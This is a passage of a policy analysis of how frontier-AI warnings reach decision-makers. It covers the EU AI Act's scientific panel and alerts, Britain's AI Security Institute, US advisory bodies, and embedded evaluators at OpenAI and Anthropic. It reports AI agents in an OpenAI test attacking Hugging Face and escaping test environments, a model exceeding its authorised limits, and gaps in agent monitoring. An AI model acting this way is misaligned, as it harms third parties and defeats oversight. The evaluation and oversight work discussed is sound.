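| The AI Office considers the alert | AI Office | Up to 2 weeks |

Under these assumptions the AI Office would decide on the alert on the day of the release. The panel could save five weeks by sending the alert before it has the company's documents and leaving the AI Office to collect them, since Article 90 requires only a reasoned suspicion. Even if the panel waited, only the rapporteur (the member who leads the task) and two contributors would be allowed to see what the company sends, so at least 28 of the 31 votes would come from members who had to trust those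 three.

If the AI Office decides to act, it first informs the AI Board, where the member states are represented. A rapporteur and two contributors from the panel then advise the Commission on what to do. It has three main options:

- Under Article 91, it can demand documents. Each demand must state its purpose and a deadline, and warn of fines for false or incomplete answers, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains.
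- Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself if the documents are not enough, and it may appoint a member of the panel to do this.
- Under Article 93, it can require the company to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

dpa-AFX reports that a company with inadequate safeguards risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

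None of these measures would repair the water companies' software. An alert concerns a model and goes to the AI Office, and panel members may not reveal confidential information they learn through their work, so someone else in the Commission or a national government would have to warn the companies.

### What the Commission still decides

The AI Office must decide what to do about an alert, but it doesn't have to act on it. Under Article 90, the Commission "may" use its powers. The Act's preamble is firmer. In *Recital 163*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, alerts "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", but a recital only explains a law and creates no duty.

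The AI Office must give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for documents, but the regulation does not require reasons for closing an alert, which is the more serious decision. The EU's two-week deadline for answering an alert is much shorter than the 90 days allowed for responding to American transport safety recommendations, but the EU does not require public reasons for a refusal. The two weeks start only once the alert is complete, and the AI Office can ask for more information at any time before it decides.

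The public might never hear of a closed alert, because the regulation doesn't list alerts among the things the panel's secretariat must publish. The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, unless they would reveal trade secrets or harm the EU's strategic interests.

The Commission also has some influence over what the panel examines. Members may prepare an alert on their own initiative at any time, but only a rapporteur can request documents, and the Commission and the panel's secretariat control the rapporteur's appointment. The AI Office and the Commission's research centre jointly run the secretariat. Members are paid only for work the AI Office has requested, so they are not paid for alerts they initiate. A determined majority could still send an alert, but a professor with a full teaching load may well choose the paid work.

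Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers a model that is still being tested. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports the argument that the Act's research exemption covers testing. The EU AI Act Newsletter summarises an analysis by Farrell, who thinks the Act covers dangerous hacking abilities throughout a model's life, including before training is complete, if the company plans to sell the model in the EU. If the narrower reading is right, the AI Office might have to wait for the release before it could act in the water case, which would be too late for an open-weight model.

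### The panel's first six months

The Commission adopted the panel's rules in March 2025 but appointed its members only on 1 June 2026. The panel had existed for about six weeks when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The AI Office gained the power to investigate and fine companies only on 2 August. Before then, an official said the office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with companies (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Researchers and campaigners urged the Commission to use its new powers early.

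On 29 August the AI Office sent its first binding requests for information, which covered security, outside testing and monitoring of models after release. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Both had already handed over some documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found those documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report that Constantin cites.

The panel held a special meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October. It discussed the recent incidents, whether people can still monitor what models are doing, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. Its members then contributed questions to further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission asked about every case in which a model had broken out of its test environment, whether any had affected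 the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* dates what are probably the same questions to 6 November, almost four months after the attack.

Companies already had to report serious incidents to the AI Office, and Virkkunen said they had done so. But she admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. An adviser who depends on company reports won't learn about anything the company hasn't noticed.

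The panel's questions are a real but modest example of advice being acted on. The Commission had already chosen the subject and written to the companies, and it might well have asked how many incidents there were even without the panel. The Commission is also the only source for what the panel contributed. The case resembles the trial in the US Congress, where researchers improved work on subjects the offices had already taken up.

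The panel first met in person on 23 November. It began planning work on testing methods, cyberattacks, manipulation, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, and the AI Office invited members to propose other topics. The Commission's account mentions no qualified alert, and no public report of one had appeared by then, so the panel has probably not adopted any. This isn't necessarily a failure, since the AI Office would have learned nothing new from an alert about the Hugging Face attack, though an alert would have forced a decision within two weeks.

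An alert would add more if the panel noticed a danger before the AI Office did, which depends on access to new models. The EU has not always had that access in time. It had to wait months for one of the most important models, according to the headline of Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026).

Other scientists addressed senior European politicians that autumn, but had no legal right to an answer. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who has long warned about AI, spoke to the EU's national leaders in Dublin on 13 November, along with the chief executive of the French company Mistral. The leaders agreed to return to the subject on 5 February 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. On 16 November, the Commission's chief scientific advisers and its ethics group published a joint statement,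 *The next phase of artificial intelligence* (Ethics Advice Mechanism). They called for stronger testing of AI that is highly autonomous or hard to reverse, faster progress on lower-risk uses, and a European ability to evaluate models without relying on the companies that make them.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain has placed its experts closer to the prime minister but given them much less legal power. The AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Companies let it test leading models before release. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the Prime Minister's AI adviser and previously led a governance team at OpenAI.

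Leung has direct access to both the prime minister and the institute's testers, and the EU's panel has no equivalent of either. If the testers found the break-in at the water utilities, Leung could tell the prime minister the same day and put the prime minister's questions to the people who ran the test. The EU's experts would first have to collect signatures for a request to see the documents.

The disadvantage is that the prime minister hears about the institute's tests from one of the people who run it, who has reason to view the tests favourably. Leung has an institute of specialists to support her, so she is much less isolated than Lindemann was. But if she and the testers disagreed about how dangerous a model was, no rule would guarantee that the prime minister heard both views.

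The best-documented case of the institute's influence concerns Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. The institute published detailed tests of these abilities within six days, and the government then wrote to business leaders, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter. A letter is about the easiest action a government can take, but it can reach the people who have to repair their software, which an EU alert can't do. The order of events doesn't prove that the tests caused the letter, and nobody has shown how many companies acted on it.

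The institute may have more influence on the companies. It says its access enables it to "support their safety-related decisions". This is plausible, because a company has good reason to fix a weakness before attackers find it. But outsiders can't tell how often companies changed a safeguard or delayed a release because of its findings, or how often they ignored them.

Britain has no law on frontier AI that would let the government require companies to cooperate. Farrell notes that the British approach depends on the companies' goodwill, and recommends combining Britain's technical expertise with the EU's legal powers. The lack of a law doesn't prove that ministers ignore their advisers, because they might accept every test result and still fear that regulation would drive companies away or end the voluntary access the tests depend on. But three years after the Bletchley summit, close contact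 between experts and prime ministers has not produced binding rules.

British and European advice also overlaps more than it appears to, because Yoshua Bengio, who helps lead both international assessments, sits on the institute's advisory board and the EU's Scientific Panel. A warning from all four bodies would therefore not be four independent opinions.

### Advisory bodies in the United States

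American presidents can end an advisory body as easily as Nixon ended PSAC. The Department of Homeland Security created an AI Safety and Security Board in 2024 to advise on protecting critical infrastructure, such as power and water supplies. Its members included the chief executives of leading AI companies. The board ended after less than a year, in January 2025, the month Donald Trump returned to office. That was too short a time to tell whether its advice made any infrastructure safer.

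In June 2025 the new administration renamed the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and changed its priorities. The center develops standards and tests models under voluntary agreements with companies. Like its British counterpart, it has technical staff inside government who can examine a model, but it can't stop a release.

The National Academies are much better protected from a hostile president, because they are private bodies with a charter from Congress. *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety* (Kearney, 2026) describes their recent work, which includes reports on AI in biotechnology and on the future of jobs, and a rapid consultation in 2026 on cybersecurity. The consultation concluded that AI would increase cybersecurity risks in the near term but could improve security in the long run, given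 investment and coordination. Kearney lists the Academies' publications but no decisions that followed from them, and the Academies can't make a president read their reports.

In October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", but scientists' role in it is still unclear. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), co-chairs a working group that Trump created. This group, which may or may not be the Super Intelligence Force, ordered all AI companies to report safety incidents immediately. Most advisory bodies never achieve a step this strong, and the officials who took it had power of their own.

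Ferguson's agency is also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over harm that AI might do to consumers. On 14 October it sent each company an information demand of more than 50 pages, and on 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Reuters called this the first official enforcement action in the United States over AI agents that had got out of control. The incidents seem to have prompted it without a formal warning from scientists. This fits the pattern elsewhere, in which governments respond much more readily to observed events than to forecasts.

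Officials who act without scientific advisers still have to make scientific judgements. In September Ferguson said that reviews of the logs showed the systems had followed instructions and not acted on their own. The UN panel reached a very different conclusion about the Hugging Face attack. Ferguson may be right, but a scientific committee with access to the logs could have published its reasoning for others to check.

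### How far each body depends on those in office

A law can protect an advisory body from abolition, but it does much less to make anyone listen.

| Body | What it rests on | Who could end or reshape it | Who must answer its warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Scientific Panel | The AI Act | EU lawmakers, by amending the Act | The AI Office, within two weeks |
| UK AI Security Institute | A decision by ministers | Ministers | Nobody |
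| UK Prime Minister's AI adviser | The prime minister's choice | The prime minister | Nobody |
| US Homeland Security board | A decision by the department | The department, which ended it in 2025 | Nobody |
| US National Academies | A charter from Congress | Congress | Nobody |

In February 2025 ministers renamed the British institute from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and gave more emphasis to crime and national security, without needing a vote in Parliament. Leung's influence depends even more directly on one person, because a new prime minister could appoint somebody else or leave the post empty. The advantage is that prime ministers are more likely to listen to an adviser they chose personally, as Churchill listened to Lindemann, with both good and bad results.

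The EU's panel is the hardest to abolish, but it depends on the Commission's willingness to confront American companies. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price", as Soares reports. A Commission that feared tariffs could close an alert about an American model for reasons unrelated to the science, and the regulation wouldn't require it to explain why. Requiring the Commission to publish its reasons for closing an alert would be a small change to the rules and would make such a decision harder to hide.

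The experts' terms end in June 2028. The Commission will then decide whom to reappoint, and members who hope to stay may hesitate to send an alert it would not welcome. A single, longer, non-renewable term would remove that incentive, but the panel would lose experienced members who could otherwise have been reappointed.

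## Independent evaluators and safety advisers inside AI companies

Regulators and government testers mostly see what AI companies choose to show them. Someone who works inside a company can notice a danger earlier and tell the people who decide whether to train, release or withdraw a model. Companies can appoint their own advisers to do this, such as an ethics board, a safety committee or internal auditors. Since autumn 2026, they have also admitted embedded evaluators from outside organisations.

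### Advisers the company appoints

In *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023), Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier list the choices a company has to make about the board's responsibilities, legal form, membership, decision-making and resources. The most important choice for getting warnings acted on is probably whether the company has to follow the board's decisions.

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, had an ethics board that could only advise. In 2022 most of its members voted against a trial of Taser-armed drones for the police. Soon afterwards, following a school shooting in Texas, the chief executive announced that Axon would develop such drones for schools. Nine members resigned, and the company paused the project. The public resignations seem to have led to the pause when the board's advice had not changed the company's plans, but members who resign give up their position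 on the board and cannot use the same method again.

Internal auditors have the narrower job of checking whether a company's risk controls work. They report to the board of directors instead of to the executives whose work they check. Schuett argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2025) that such auditors could give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and receive complaints from whistleblowers. He concedes that senior managers can capture them and that the benefits depend on how good the individual auditors are.

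Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The code similarly separates the jobs of overseeing risks, owning them, monitoring how the company manages them, and assuring the board that the controls work. Whoever leads the monitoring should not also run the research or products that create the risk. This separation is sensible, but filling the posts may achieve little by itself, since American banks that had to appoint a chief risk officer after 2010 did not become measurably safer.

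A few companies have given safety bodies more than an advisory role. In 2024 OpenAI said that its board's Safety and Security Committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns, a power close to a veto. OpenAI is also the source of the clearest recent case of a company holding back a model. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do.

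That costly decision shows that a warning from inside a company can stop a release. But the reported reason was a test result that executives could read for themselves, at a time when the attack on Hugging Face had made them unusually wary. The case doesn't show whether they would have listened to a committee that disagreed with them.

### The case for letting outsiders in

OpenAI says that since GPT-4 it has supported independent testing of early versions of its models before release. But many outside tests have come late, when a company was about to release a finished model. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming (covertly working against their developers), argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such late testing misses some of the worst risks.

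AI companies use new models internally, often for months, before anyone else can. A scheming model might cause harm during that time, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in a test at OpenAI. Apollo Research says a check of the final model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development.

Many risks also depend on how the company behaves. An outsider who receives only the model can't tell whether the company's monitoring covers every place where staff use the model, or how staff respond to its alerts. Because models can sometimes detect tests, records of their ordinary work inside the company may reveal more than another test.

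Apollo Research stands to benefit from this conclusion, since it was already preparing to become an embedded evaluator. The argument is still persuasive for dangers that arise inside a company. It is weaker for misuse by customers, which outsiders can study reasonably well once they have access to the model and its safeguards.

### From a pledge to negotiations

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI companies to pace the development of frontier AI, with embedded evaluators as the first step. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, he wanted the evaluators to be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on 12 September that his company would do the same, and promised evaluators "employee-like access".

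Six days later more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It asked companies to:

- use evaluators that they don't own, that have no other significant business with them and whose pay doesn't depend on the findings
- admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree
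- let evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and speak directly to the company's board
- protect evaluators from retaliation, including lawsuits and the loss of funding
- give them the access of a senior employee who does similar work, including private conversations with staff

The signatories accepted that companies could remove sensitive information from a report but wanted a time limit on the process. They did not ask for evaluators to have a vote on releases, or for companies to respond to the evaluators' findings.

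Independent evaluation was also one of the four measures in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Donald Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed in late September. Trump called the accord "morally binding". As Reuters points out, it does not specify how to conduct the evaluations, so the companies and the evaluators had to settle this between themselves.

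The companies' initial position fell short of their public promises. On 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks who spoke to Reuters. Three days later, Anthropic seemed to have softened its position. It said that the sources' description did not fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before already controlled their methods, conclusions and publications. OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports, only to remove confidential information.

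### Anthropic's terms with METR

Anthropic announced an agreement with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, on 15 October. Reuters reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of the model's architecture. Anthropic is encouraging its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

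Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR can publicly disagree with a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

This right to complain is valuable because readers who don't know that Anthropic removed a passage will take the report as complete. If they learn of the removal, and that METR thought it unjustified, they have a reason to be suspicious and can ask questions.

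Anthropic gives outside evaluators one of three levels of access, and METR has the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is at the lowest level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider rights afterwards. A new evaluator therefore depends most on the company's approval while it is still seeking more access, which could make it reluctant to report bad news.

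### The dismissals at OpenAI

During these talks, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for the way he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Balesni said OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and that he denied sharing any of its intellectual property.

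OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, and added that its work required a high degree of trust, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, writes that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers. He does not claim to know whether OpenAI was justified, and acknowledges that a company may have good legal and ethical reasons not to publish the details of a dismissal.

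Nobody outside OpenAI has seen enough evidence to decide between these accounts. But for an embedded evaluator, the effect on other employees may matter more than the company's motive. An engineer who thinks colleagues lost their jobs for talking to METR will probably say less to the next evaluator, even if OpenAI had a good reason it can't disclose.

The three wrote to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and other safety bodies. They asked the company to keep its promise about embedded evaluators, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and support open discussion between its researchers and outsiders. They also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. A research leader at OpenAI told staff that the company "strongly agreed" with the recommendations, though it had so far only stated its agreement.

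### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced the first phase of its programme, for which it had chosen Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's statement that the work supports its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the announcement did not mention Altman's stronger promise of 12 September.

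Apollo Research has published the most detailed terms. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI. They will study whether training rewards models for subverting human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has occurred in internal use, and whether people could detect the reasoning behind it.

METR will look for misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score. METR can set its own priorities within that run, and has also preliminarily agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring system. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, and will mainly help OpenAI's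 researchers find and correct problems during training.

The table compares these terms with Anthropic's.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to systems | Roughly that of the company's risk teams, with three exclusions | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | METR: one training run. Transluce: approved models and documents. Goodfire: "deep access" |
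| Access to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to talk freely | Approved staff, and others once OpenAI knows | Transluce: approved researchers |
| Duration | Not stated | Four months | Not stated |
| Publication | No veto. METR can dispute redactions | Two reports. Apollo Research can explain the effect of redactions | After OpenAI removes confidential information |
| Payment | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
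| Who chooses the evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI |

The largest difference is in access to people. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an OpenAI employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read Slack, where employees discuss their work. She said conversations with employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

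The dismissed researchers had asked for clear rules on contact with outsiders, and these rules are fairly clear but narrow. Evaluators most need to meet employees whose worries managers don't share, but those employees may well stay silent if the company will find out about the conversation.

Under an unusual rule, Apollo Research can't publish what it hears from OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and also makes a refusal visible, much like METR's right to dispute a redaction. OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable.

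Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves individual members of the assessors' teams and can withhold information from Apollo Research for security, technical or intellectual property reasons. It also notes that OpenAI admitted in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed in October. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over another matter. Korbak called Altman's original promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to drop.

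OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Mowshowitz thinks the agreements fall short of the pledge but welcomes them, since nobody was forcing OpenAI to sign them. That seems fair, although OpenAI was under heavy political pressure, and California sued it the week of the announcement.

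### Scale, dependence and trade secrets

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expected METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, and pointed out that large banks get whole teams of examiners.

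Outside investigators can have too little time to read all the evidence, as happened in the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. To read them all, each researcher would have had to get through about eight a minute for eight hours a day. The researchers gave much of the reading to AI agents instead, and acknowledged that these had much worse judgement than human researchers.

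Evaluators can read a random sample of records instead of all of them. Suppose agents misbehave in one of every 100 recorded tasks. An evaluator who reads 300 randomly chosen records has about a 95% chance of finding at least one case, however large the company is. If agents misbehave in one of every 1,000 tasks, the chance falls to about 26%. A small team can therefore find common problems in a very large company but will often miss rare ones, and it will miss more if the agents hide the evidence. Krell concluded that Anthropic should add evaluators as its models become more capable.

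Evaluators' dependence on the company may be harder to fix than the shortage of people. An evaluator that offends a company may not be invited back. METR and Redwood said that, at OpenAI's request, they removed nothing important to their conclusions about the Hugging Face attack, but they did change the report's structure, emphasis and tone after hearing the company's comments. Reuters reports that they also admitted that, when drafting and redacting it, they took into account the risk of discouraging companies from inviting evaluators after serious incidents. Few advisers are so open about this mild form of capture.

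METR was evidently able to criticise Anthropic without losing its access. In May 2026 it published a review that rejected part of an Anthropic risk report, and five months later Anthropic gave it more access than anyone else. This one case doesn't prove that other companies will behave the same way.

Goodfire's independence is more doubtful because it sells its technology to AI developers. OpenAI discussed buying it for more than $5 billion, at least four times its February valuation, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese report that draws on The Information. Goodfire's managers thought it would be worth more if it stayed independent and sold to several companies. Anthropic invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter would exclude evaluators that have other significant business with the company they assess, and Mowshowitz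 thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

Evaluators have little bargaining power even when they agree on what they want. Transluce's chief executive and two colleagues signed the Forum's letter in a personal capacity, and the letter included a demand for the same level of access that a senior employee has. Two months later, Transluce accepted an agreement under which OpenAI must approve the models, documents and researchers Transluce sees. Refusing would have left Transluce with no access.

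The companies' main objection to giving evaluators wider access is that evaluators might pass trade secrets to a rival. The companies have discussed having employees watch the evaluators, and barring people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so such a ban could apply to individual staff but not to the whole organisation.

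The worry about secrets is reasonable, because a training method can be worth billions of dollars and an evaluator who has understood it can't forget it. But a trade secret may also be evidence of danger. For example, whether a model reasons in text that people can read may depend on its architecture, which is one of the subjects Anthropic keeps closed to METR. A company that alone decides which facts are secret can hide a danger without disputing a finding. One solution would be to let a third party, with a duty of confidentiality to both sides, rule on disputed redactions.

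### Whether anyone has to act on the findings

Evaluators have access and, to different degrees, a right to publish, but none of the published terms gives them a vote on a release, a veto or a right to a reply. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding "may not amount to much" if the findings carry little weight in decisions.

Goodfire can probably get its findings acted on most directly, because it works with the researchers who can correct the training. It also has the closest commercial ties to the industry of any of the assessors. METR, in its work at Anthropic, is much freer to tell the public what it finds, but it has no formal way to make the company respond.

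The published assessments so far mostly evaluate the companies' own claims. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on whether its Claude Opus 4.6 model might commit sabotage, and assessed what Anthropic had removed from the public version. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of another Anthropic risk report, on the use of AI in AI research. METR did not think that report "adequately supports its conclusion". It said a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. It also thought the argument overlooked one way AI research might speed up substantially.

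The review was useful to anyone deciding how far to trust Anthropic's report. There is no public evidence that it changed a decision about a model, though such a review might well lead a company to improve its next report.

The case closest to a changed decision was a pilot at OpenAI that ran from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's agents, and they found several weaknesses. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI says it has since repaired every weakness that affected the safeguards in use, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. The evaluators had no right in this pilot to disclose redactions on their own.

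Something similar happened with GPT-5.5 in April. Britain's AI Security Institute took six hours to find a way around the model's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version before the release, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). In both cases the company seems to have acted on the advice, but only the company itself has reported that the fix worked. Granting evaluators a right to repeat the test would take the company little effort, because the evaluators have already done the difficult part.

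These repairs were also small precautions that OpenAI had its own reasons to take. No published case shows an embedded evaluator persuading a reluctant company to delay a model or stop a training run. The arrangements are only weeks old, so the absence of such a case is not yet evidence that embedded evaluators can't do this.

Evaluators can also influence people who have power over the company. Altman made his promise after METR's findings on the Hugging Face attack became public, and outside reports on how far Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own research have added to demands for regulation. A report's effect is hard to separate from that of the incident it describes, but OpenAI did not discover the full extent of the attack on its own, and the public would have known less without the report.

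Publication can still come too late. Suppose an evaluator began a four-month assessment eight weeks before a release and found the break-in at the water utilities on the first day. If the finding appeared only in the final report, the public would read it about two months after the release. The evaluator would have to persuade someone inside the company before then. Direct access to the board, which the AI Evaluator Forum asked for, would help most at a company like OpenAI, where a board committee has said it can delay a release. The utilities would also need a warning, but an evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement can't simply call them, so the agreement would have to state whom the evaluator may alert in an emergency and how soon.
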